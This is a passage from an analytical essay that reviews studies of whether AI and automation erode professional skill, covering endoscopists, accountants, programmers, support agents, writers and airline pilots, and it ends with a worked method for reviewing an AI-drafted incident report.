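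Another objection is that the doctors may have hurried. Endoscopists inspect the bowel mainly while withdrawing the camera, and they find less if they hurry. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors could have been rushed or tired because the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. This is possible, but the count includes only diagnostic colonoscopies. If these replaced screening colonoscopies, the doctors may have been no busier than before.

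Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Bainbridge argued that operators lose skill when automation takes away their practice, but these endoscopists had hardly stopped practising. They performed 648 diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, compared with 795 before. If AI did cause the fall, a change of habit is a more likely explanation than a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on. A doctor used to the software's prompts might search less thoroughly without them, yet search as well as ever if reminded.

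In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a gentler interpretation. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts; an endoscopist might concentrate on exposing every fold of the bowel, for instance. They call this skill reallocation and say the Polish results show it is already happening. But nobody measured whether the doctors improved at anything else, so the results show at most a loss of skill.

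Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) repeat a further objection in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that the secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.071) because the number of adenomas varies so much between patients. Advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy, but the confidence interval extends about 0.03 either way, so their rate could have fallen or risen by nearly half.

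More worryingly, much of the fall came from a few doctors. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women performed about a quarter of the colonoscopies but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. Their sex is unlikely to be the reason, and a change at one or two centres could produce the same pattern. Detection fell at all four centres, but most at the two that had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that detection at those two may have been unusually high in the autumn and then returned to normal.

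Three of the researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents. Sánchez likewise calls it a signal from a single study with a weak design, which can't establish how large or lasting any loss of skill might be.

### Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed doctors for longer and took the AI away altogether. (Mori also worked on the Polish research.) Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least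 one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors detected significantly more with AI. After the AI was removed, neither group's detection differed significantly from its starting level. Among the experienced doctors, three detected less than before and three detected more, and the group's odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12.

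The overall figures overstate how much of its improvement the less experienced group kept, which appears to be over half. Three of its seven members performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates for the group. With fewer of their results in the total, the group's rate would have risen even if nobody had improved. After the researchers adjusted for who had performed each colonoscopy, the odds ratio was 1.03.

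The result for experienced doctors is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. With a starting rate of 28.3%, the confidence interval corresponds to a later rate of about 23% to 31%. The same calculation for the Polish doctors gives about 17% to 26%, so a fall to 24% or 25% is compatible with both results. A rough calculation from the two intervals suggests that a gap this large between the odds ratios would arise about 7% of the time if AI had the same true effect in both countries. With just over 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase, the Norwegian researchers would have missed a true three-point fall among experienced doctors about two times in three.

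The estimate of 0.93 also doesn't account for changes in the patients. In the last phase, fewer of the experienced doctors' patients were there for follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, and about half of such patients have a polyp of 5 mm or more. That change alone could explain most of the one-point fall in the table.

The two research groups also measured different things. The Polish rate includes adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian one leaves out every polyp under 5 mm. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which most of the benefit from AI came from small adenomas. If doctors who rely on AI stop looking for small adenomas, a count of larger polyps would miss much of the loss. The Norwegian doctors also judged size by eye, against an instrument in the picture, and counted polyps that weren't adenomas.

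The studies also differed in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted performance, while the experienced Norwegians performed their last-phase colonoscopies about four months, on average, after their AI-assisted ones. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss may occur during use and disappear after the tool is removed, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. The less experienced doctors had an even longer gap and were still learning, so ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss.

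Perhaps the most important difference is how much the doctors relied on the AI. The experienced Norwegians found no more with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues raise the possibility that some were averse to using it. Doctors who ignore a tool can hardly become dependent on it, so the Norwegian results are a weak test of what happens to experienced people who do rely on one.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

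Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They grouped the doctors by whether they had a detection rate of at least 25% before the AI was installed. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study included 53 endoscopists and was not randomised.

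They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that compares each result with a standard. In its simplest form, if the standard is to find an adenoma in 25% of colonoscopies, each colonoscopy that finds one adds 0.75 to the doctor's score and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. Her score ends up where it started if she exactly meets the standard, rises if she does better, and falls if she does worse.

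In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors with high initial rates continued to improve over the three years, and those with low initial rates showed no significant change. This is the longest follow-up of the three studies, and these doctors, like the Polish ones, alternated between working with and without AI. But a cumulative sum is better at revealing poor performance than at measuring a small loss. If the standard were 25%, the line for a doctor who slipped from 40% to 35% would still rise, by about 10 points per 100 colonoscopies instead of 15. The doctors could also have improved over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

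| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced | 53, no novices |
| What they counted | Colonoscopies with an adenoma or cancer | Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Colonoscopies with an adenoma |
| When the doctors worked unassisted | On AI-off days, in the first few months of use | After the AI had been removed | In rooms without AI, over three years |
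| Unassisted detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | No decline |

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the Japanese results, welcomes them but warns that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, though they can't have been inexperienced in the ordinary sense, since each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

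A later letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors in the Japanese research found larger adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and found cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so it is at least as likely that the two groups of patients differed despite the matching. If the kind of patient sent to the rooms without AI also changed over the three years, stable detection there could hide a decline in skill.

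### The accountants who had to start again

The endoscopists kept examining patients themselves, but a group of Finnish accountants handed a whole process over to software for more than ten years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes what happened when their employer took the software away. The company, called AccComp in the paper, provided IT and financial services and had almost 1,000 employees. The software followed fixed rules and was not AI in the current sense, but it was closer to a drafting tool than the colonoscopy system is, because it produced finished work for a professional to sign.

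The software handled fixed assets, meaning things a company owns and uses for years. If a company buys a server for €10,000 and spreads the cost evenly over five years, it records an expense of €2,000 each year. If it scraps the server after three years, it has to write off the remaining €4,000. A company typically has many such assets and has to report them correctly for tax, and accountants can be legally responsible for the result.

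In 2015 AccComp replaced both this software and its general accounting system with a single new system. Unless someone modified it, the new system did not automate fixed assets, and accountants had to calculate the depreciation themselves, typically in a spreadsheet. They had lost some of their expertise and had to relearn complicated manual work, and they thought they were likely to make mistakes. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

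In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues use the same case to explain why the loss went unnoticed for so long. The loss began with a sensible decision to let reliable software do tedious calculations. Because the results were consistently right, the accountants stopped following how the software produced them. One said, "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". They also had no reason to do the calculations by hand, so they lost the practice that would have maintained their skill.

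At this point the accountants could still have noticed a problem by checking the software's output. But to see that a depreciation figure is wrong, an accountant needs some idea of what it should be, and they were losing that knowledge along with the rest of their expertise. An accountant who no longer examines the figures closely also gets no reminder of how much she has forgotten. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say that reliance made people complacent, and that complacency weakened their awareness of the process, their efforts to stay competent and their assessment of the output. The researchers call this a vicious circle because the less people could do without the software, the more they had to rely on it.

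Managers had even less evidence of the accountants' own skill, because the work still got done and its quality reflected both the accountants and the software. The software's supplier also gave general advice on managing fixed assets, so AccComp could buy some of the knowledge its staff were losing. Nobody routinely had to do the job without the software, so the company found out what its accountants could do unaided only after it had discontinued the software.

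This account is plausible, and the researchers checked it with professional accountants, but it rests on one company. They conducted 18 interviews with 16 people, starting in November 2016, after the software had gone. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned it, and two of those worked directly on fixed assets. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before the software arrived or when it left. Some of the disruption must have come from having more work to do. Anyone who joined during the automated decade may never have learned the calculations, which would be never-skilling.

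Automation doesn't always cause deskilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite Sayed, who found none among employees using company-wide planning software, and Orellana, who found that people who came to know less about a task could make up for it by knowing more about the system. Knowing the system can only make up for that loss while the company keeps using it.

### Knowing how, and knowing whether it is right

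The accountants most clearly lost procedural knowledge. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish knowing *what* a write-off is from knowing *how* to carry one out. Someone can remember that a scrapped server has to come off the books and still be unable to make the entry. The vicious circle implies that the accountants would also have become more likely to approve a report with a wrong write-off in it, because the ability to assess output is one of those it weakens. This is an inference, since nobody showed them flawed reports. The best evidence that judgement suffers comes from auditing, where researchers cited in the 2018 paper have linked long-term use of decision aids to poorer knowledge of both kinds.

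In colonoscopy, the Polish doctors' judgement may have slipped, meaning their ability to notice an adenoma and recognise what it is. Steering the camera is a procedural skill, and they still reached the far end of the bowel in about 99% of examinations, as one would expect, since the AI never did the steering. Airline pilots are a stricter comparison because automation does fly the plane for them, and they tend to keep their manual skills better than the thinking that goes with them.

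### Measuring deskilling properly

AccComp could have learned about its problem years earlier by asking its accountants to work out a few assets by hand each year and comparing their answers with the software's. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately. A combined figure would hide a loss of skill for as long as the AI compensated for it.

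An audit could reveal a decline but couldn't show that AI had caused it. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors, not just patients, to receive the tool now or later. They would measure unassisted performance in both groups before the first group got the tool, while it used the tool, and at several points after the tool was removed. If both groups declined, a change in patients or workload would be the likely cause. If only the group with the tool declined and then recovered within weeks of losing it, the doctors had probably changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which every doctor works under both conditions. Doctors who had the tool first might carry a loss of skill into the period without it, so the analysis would need to account for that.

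The researchers would also need to record withdrawal times and test the doctors on videos in which experts had already found every polyp. The videos would give a true catch rate and rule out changes in the patients as an explanation. As with the lawyers, reminding the doctors to search thoroughly would show whether those who did badly had lost the skill or merely stopped using it. In live examinations, researchers would need about 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 25.4%. That is more than four times as many as the Polish centres had before they introduced the AI.

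Removing the tool tests a doctor's judgment less directly in drafting than in colonoscopy. An endoscopist working without AI still has to find polyps, but a hospital doctor working without drafting software has to write the discharge summary instead of judging it. If she writes a poor one after two years with the software, her writing skill has declined, but she might still notice the wrong blood thinner in somebody else's draft. Seeding errors in drafts would test her ability to judge them. A hospital that already uses the software can no longer measure the skill she started with, but it can test her now and a year from now, with different drafts of equal difficulty, to find out whether she is getting worse.

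## Programmers, support agents and writers: how the manner of use changes what is learned

The endoscopists and accountants had mastered their work before the tools arrived, so researchers looked for skills they had lost. Programmers have to keep learning throughout their careers because they regularly work with unfamiliar code. If an AI assistant writes that code, even experienced programmers may never learn it. Researchers can test for this never-skilling in about an hour. Some have also looked at how people used the assistant, and found large differences in learning between one way of using it and another.

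### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. The first task was to print a timer every second while other functions ran. None of the programmers had used Trio before, but 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less.

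Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running GPT-4o that had access to their code and could write the whole solution on request. The others had only the instructions and examples. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but either gap is large. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 people without it did not.

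The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Programmers with the assistant had seen plenty of working Trio code, so they could follow it fairly well. Those without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. If this explanation is right, a person can learn to read drafts fluently without learning to see what is wrong with them. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and with 26 people in each group the ranking could be due to chance.

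The programmers also had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin told them to finish as fast as they could and paid everyone the same $150. An employee who must maintain the code next month might ask the assistant more questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a week later.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

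| What they did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
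| Repeatedly asked the assistant to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The programmers who scored highest began much like those who delegated everything, by taking code from the assistant, and then asked about it until they understood it. There were only two of them, but they show that someone can start from a machine's draft and still learn the material. Time spent with the tool is a poor measure of thought, since the people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code worked the longest and learned the least.

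The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. The experiment can't establish that a programmer who asks for explanations loses nothing by using AI, because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who got the assistant but the programmers chose how to use it. Someone who asks how Trio handles errors may be more curious or more able than someone who pastes in the answer, and might have scored 69% without the assistant. The group without AI also included people who would have delegated everything if they could, so it isn't a fair comparison for the more engaged half of the other group.

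*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews research on AI and learning, and distinguishes the kind of help researchers offer from the share of the thinking people do themselves. Three of the experiments it reviews randomly assigned the kind of help, but none assigned the share of the thinking. That share is harder to control because people can passively use a tool that gives hints or question one that gives answers.

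### A dozen problems with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) shows through a series of experiments that patterns of use people choose for themselves can be misleading. Participants recruited online solved fraction problems or answered reading-comprehension questions. Roughly half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fractions, it already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

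| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives the better estimate for fractions. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second, the researchers tested everyone without AI at the start and based the exclusions on those results. The gap between the groups was 17 percentage points in the first experiment and 6 in the second.

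The evidence that AI made people give up is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be due to chance. In all three experiments, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap in solved problems, and extra wrong answers for the rest.

People don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour, so this is unlikely to be deskilling. Those who never had AI had just worked through the practice problems themselves, while many of those who had it had copied the answers, so some of the gap is missed practice. Some people may also have been annoyed to lose a useful tool. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take. If that also happens at work, a doctor used to finished summaries might start to feel that opening a patient's chart to check a medicine list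 is slow. But the researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI, and acknowledge that the effect might not last even a few hours.

Cheating could also have widened the gap. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help, but anyone in the no-AI group who secretly used a chatbot throughout would still have had it for the last three problems, when the other group lost theirs. Shen and Tamkin found in pilots on one online platform that between a quarter and a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, so they switched platforms and checked screen recordings.

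At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This seems to strongly support asking for hints.

But the remaining 37 people said they hadn't used the assistant, and they solved 89%. People in the no-AI group had also practised without help, yet they solved only 77%. A rough calculation suggests that a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Ignoring the assistant can't have improved their fractions, so these 37 people were probably abler or more motivated to begin with. The groups had not differed significantly on the opening test, but it had only three easy problems, too few to measure ability well. The people who asked for hints may also have differed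 from the rest in ways the test missed.

### Assigning the manner of use

Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning the kind of help. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes the experiment, in which nearly 1,000 high-school students got either ordinary maths practice, an unrestricted chatbot, or a tutor built to give hints instead of solutions. Scores during practice were 48% higher with the chatbot than with ordinary practice, and 127% higher with the tutor. Compared with the ordinary-practice group, the chatbot group scored 17% lower on a later exam without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same.

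This is better evidence that the manner of help matters than either set of usage patterns, because people chose those patterns themselves. But the tutor more than doubled practice scores without leaving students measurably better at maths. A school or firm that judged the tool by the work people did with it would have greatly overestimated how much they learned.

Some of these losses last. In a trial by Barcaui that Fan reviews, 120 people studied with unrestricted chatbot use or in the traditional way. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

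Other people learn more with AI than without it. Fan describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. Again, though, participants had chosen how to use it.

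In a study by Kumar and colleagues, 968 participants practised writing or speaking with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them. On most measures they improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. A professional could use a drafting tool in the same way, by writing first and asking for criticism. She would get practice and quick feedback, although the feedback would only be as good as the tool's judgement. She would also be learning to write kind replies, which is a different skill from noticing bad ones.

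### What the support agents kept

The best evidence that AI can teach people something at work comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents whose firm gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies during conversations. On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

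The researchers found that when the software failed and the suggestions stopped, agents who had been using the assistant were still more productive than before they got it. Tsipursky adds that less experienced agents had begun to communicate more like the strongest ones.

The maths students' exam scores, by contrast, fell, and Tsipursky suggests that feedback may explain the difference. An agent reads a suggested reply, perhaps changes it, sees how the customer reacts, and then handles another customer with a similar problem. The maths student who copies a solution finds out only that it was right. Kahneman and Klein would expect the agent to learn more. But Tsipursky presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by randomly assigning agents to work with or without such feedback.

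The tasks also differ in how much of an example can be reused. A support agent who has seen a good reply to an angry customer 50 times can write a similar one when the software is down. Copying a solution is less useful to a student who must apply the same method to different numbers in an exam. A discharge summary involves both kinds of work. A doctor could learn a clear way to describe follow-up appointments from the software's drafts, but seeing the right medicine list for one patient would help her little with the next patient's.

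The outage data measure how quickly agents resolve issues, which is mostly productive skill. They don't show whether agents could spot a bad suggestion. The small decline in quality among the best agents raises some doubt about this, since they may have accepted replies worse than the ones they would have written. The evidence comes from one firm, and Tsipursky considers it weaker than a long randomised trial would be.

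### Engineers and writers on their own skills

People who use AI every day have begun to worry about whether they can still supervise it. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents said they used Claude, the company's language model, in about 60% of their work. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work to it, and they monitored the rest.

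Some of them saw that supervising Claude takes coding skill that people may lose by using it. The report calls this the "paradox of supervision", and it is Bainbridge's irony applied to programming. In one example from a security engineer, Claude proposed a solution that was clever in a dangerous way, like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest, and only someone with experience would have recognised the problem.

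The interviews also suggest how the loss might happen. An engineer who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of unrelated code and so learns how the whole system works. If Claude takes her straight to the bug, she doesn't read that code. One senior engineer felt fairly safe because they mostly used AI when they already knew what the answer should look like, which they had learned by programming "the hard way". This engineer thought someone earlier in their career would have to make a deliberate effort to keep learning.

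Their colleagues disagreed about how much this mattered. One was sure their skills were fading but thought they could recover them if necessary. Another doubted that programming would ever return to the way it was, and a third occasionally solved a problem without Claude to keep their skills up. Several also asked colleagues fewer questions than before, and one sent 80% to 90% of theirs to Claude. If Collins was right that people can learn to judge a field by talking to those who practise it, engineers who talk to each other less may be losing another source of judgement. One senior engineer missed being asked questions by juniors but thought the juniors now got better answers and learned faster.

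All of this was reported by employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. They had a reason to praise Claude, so their doubts are somewhat more credible than their estimates of productivity. But they may also be unusually inclined to worry about supervising AI. Anthropic didn't test anyone's coding, so the survey can't show that the engineers had become worse at it.

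Professional writers report a similar conflict. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 of them. Those who saw AI as a collaborator tended to report higher productivity and satisfaction, while those who saw it as a rival to outdo tended to report doing more to maintain their skills. Many held both views, and writers who strongly held both reported high productivity and high skill maintenance, but were less satisfied than those who saw AI mainly as a collaborator.

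Advising writers to resent AI in the hope of preserving their skills would be a mistake, because a writer who cares about her craft may both dislike AI and practise more without either causing the other. Varanasi and colleagues describe collaboration with AI as leading to long-term skill deterioration, but they surveyed each writer only once and asked about efforts to maintain skill, partly because people may not notice their own decline. The survey did not test whether writers could catch errors in a draft, which is different from feeling productive, feeling satisfied or practising.

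One experiment in Fan's review, in which 117 people wrote essays, did measure learning. Those who used ChatGPT wrote better essays but gained no more knowledge than those who didn't, and records of their work suggested that they monitored themselves less.

### Answering before the machine does

Writing down her own answer before seeing the draft might help a reviewer by giving her practice at the work and something to compare the draft with. Most of the evidence concerns the comparison. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's recommendation. In one of them, people decide first, then see the recommendation and can change their answer. The forcing functions reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explaining the recommendations did.

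However, people liked the designs less, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. If a hospital made answering first optional, the doctors who most needed it might well skip it. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and people were judging recommendations, which are much shorter than a drafted report.

A more recent experiment suggests that the order of reading matters. In *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people estimated a quantity after reading background information and seeing an anchor, a number that can pull estimates towards it. The pull was stronger when they saw the anchor before the background. With a true answer of 200 and an anchor of 100, the averages would correspond to estimates of about 151 with the anchor first and 168 with the background first. The paper's stated effect size is smaller than these averages imply, so the exact figures are doubtful. Nobody in this experiment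 read an AI draft either, but the result gives a doctor some reason to read the chart before the AI summary, and suggests that doing so wouldn't completely remove the summary's influence.

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's should help most when the reviewer could have got it right alone. Tsipursky describes an experiment in which 758 knowledge workers did consulting tasks. On 18 tasks suited to the AI, those who used it worked faster and better. On one problem that the researchers chose because the AI would handle it badly, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than people without it. Some of the people with AI would presumably have solved it alone. If they had written down their own answers first, they could have seen that the AI's answer differed and investigated why.

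In such disagreements, the reviewer will often be the one who is wrong. Suppose she predicts 1,000 findings across many reports and gets about 80% right, while the drafts get about 95% right, and her mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Of the 50 findings the drafts get wrong, she gets 40 right, so she has a chance to catch those errors. She gets the other 10 wrong too, and will notice a problem only if her answer differs from the draft's. But she also gets 190 of the drafts' 950 correct findings wrong. The draft is wrong in about one in six of these 230 disagreements (40 plus 190), so she has to settle each one by going back to the evidence. If she simply trusted herself, she would introduce more errors than she removed, like the physicians who may have dismissed GPT-4's correct diagnoses.

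The 190 mistakes are still useful to her because each shows her a gap in her knowledge within minutes, and reviewers seldom get such feedback otherwise. This may be the better argument for answering first when drafts are already very good, though nobody has followed reviewers long enough to show that answering first maintains their skill.

Answering first also has limits for beginners. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues that Fan reviews, students who received only prompts to reflect revised their work less often than students who were told what to change. Beginners told to think first may not know what to think about. The Minnesota law students who used AI from the start also did better when they later worked without it, which is another reason not to insist that everyone draft alone.

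### Reviewing one report

Suppose a senior engineer has to approve an AI-drafted report on why her company's payment service failed for 40 minutes. Before opening the draft, she reads the server log, a list of recent code changes and the customers' complaints. She then outlines what the report should cover, still without looking at the draft: what failed and when, why it failed, how many payments the failure affected, how staff found out, and how to prevent it happening again.

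She then predicts the main findings and notes how confident she is in each. She thinks that the cause was a change to a database setting at 14:02 (70%), that between 2,000 and 4,000 payments failed (80%), and that the automatic alarm went off late (90%). This takes her about 20 minutes, much less than writing the report would.

The draft attributes the failed payments to a surge in traffic. It says 3,100 payments failed and adds that refunds failed too. The surge is real, and if she had read the draft first, she might have found it in the log and been satisfied. Because she expected a different cause, she checks the times. Payments began to fail at 14:03, but traffic didn't rise until 14:06, when customers started trying again, so the surge was a result of the failure. The draft doesn't mention the alarm and wouldn't have reminded her of it, but it is in her outline, and the log shows that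 it went off 16 minutes late.

The figure of 3,100 fits her prediction, but 2,300 would too, so she still counts the failed payments. She hadn't thought of refunds, but the complaints confirm that the draft is right about them, and she adds them to her outline for the next report.

She takes these differences one at a time and briefly notes why she accepts or rejects each part of the draft. Students in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) also accepted or rejected eight AI suggestions individually, and one group of 65 had to justify each decision in writing. Most commercial writing tools let people accept every suggestion at once. A written reason can be a rationalisation, so the engineer's notes should point to a line in the log or a particular complaint.

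After 30 reports, she can check whether the predictions she was 70% sure of came true about 70% of the time. This tests her calibration but not her catch rate, because her notes leave out any error that she missed and the draft didn't mention.

She won't have 20 minutes for every report. If she uses the method only for serious failures, she will get little practice, so she could also use it for a few others chosen at random. A junior engineer who can't yet write such an outline could go through the log with her before either of them opens the draft.

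## Airline pilots: scheduled practice without automation

Airline pilots sometimes switch the automation off and fly the plane themselves. This goes further than predicting a report's findings before reading the draft, because an engineer who does that still gets the draft 20 minutes later. Automation can fly a modern airliner from just after take-off until landing, so pilots spend most of a flight supervising it, and their industry has had decades to work out how to keep them able to fly without it. Flying differs from writing in many ways, but cockpit automation does the work itself, as drafting software does, whereas the colonoscopy tool only points things out.

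### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. To find out which skills they keep despite this, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, about three-quarters of it in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a programmed route. A copilot working for the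 researchers did what the pilot asked but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

The researchers first tested the pilots' hand-flying skills. The pilots flew part of the route on autopilot, part by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls), and part by hand using only the basic instruments. Straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed counted as an error. While arriving at the airport, pilots made this error on 8% of speed assignments with the autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director, and 15% by hand with only the basic instruments. These differences could be due to chance. The pilots hardly ever left their course.

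Speed control differed clearly only in the missed approach, the climb away from the runway after a pilot abandons a landing. During this maneuver, pilots missed 2 of 32 speed assignments with the flight director and 12 of 32 without it. These figures follow the paper's table. Its text reverses the two conditions, but the table is more plausible because pilots had less help without the flight director. Casner and colleagues conclude that hand skills were mostly intact, if a little rusty.

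The pilots did worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer. The computer lets a pilot enter the whole route before departure, but with beacons she has to follow the aircraft's progress and reset the equipment at each point along the way.

| Navigating without the computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
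| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots remembered how to work the equipment. Most of the errors came when they had to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one of the 16 made none of these errors. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to do "flat-out intellectual work", building a picture of the flight in their heads and updating it as they go.

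The last test most resembles reviewing a draft. The researchers secretly disabled the cockpit's warning system and made one instrument give false readings while others stayed correct. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Five of them didn't visibly check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. When the heading indicator was wrong, 15 pilots remarked on it, but only ten checked the alternatives and nine worked out the fault. A doctor who feels uneasy about a medicine list but signs it without opening the chart does much the same.

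### Recent practice and wandering thoughts

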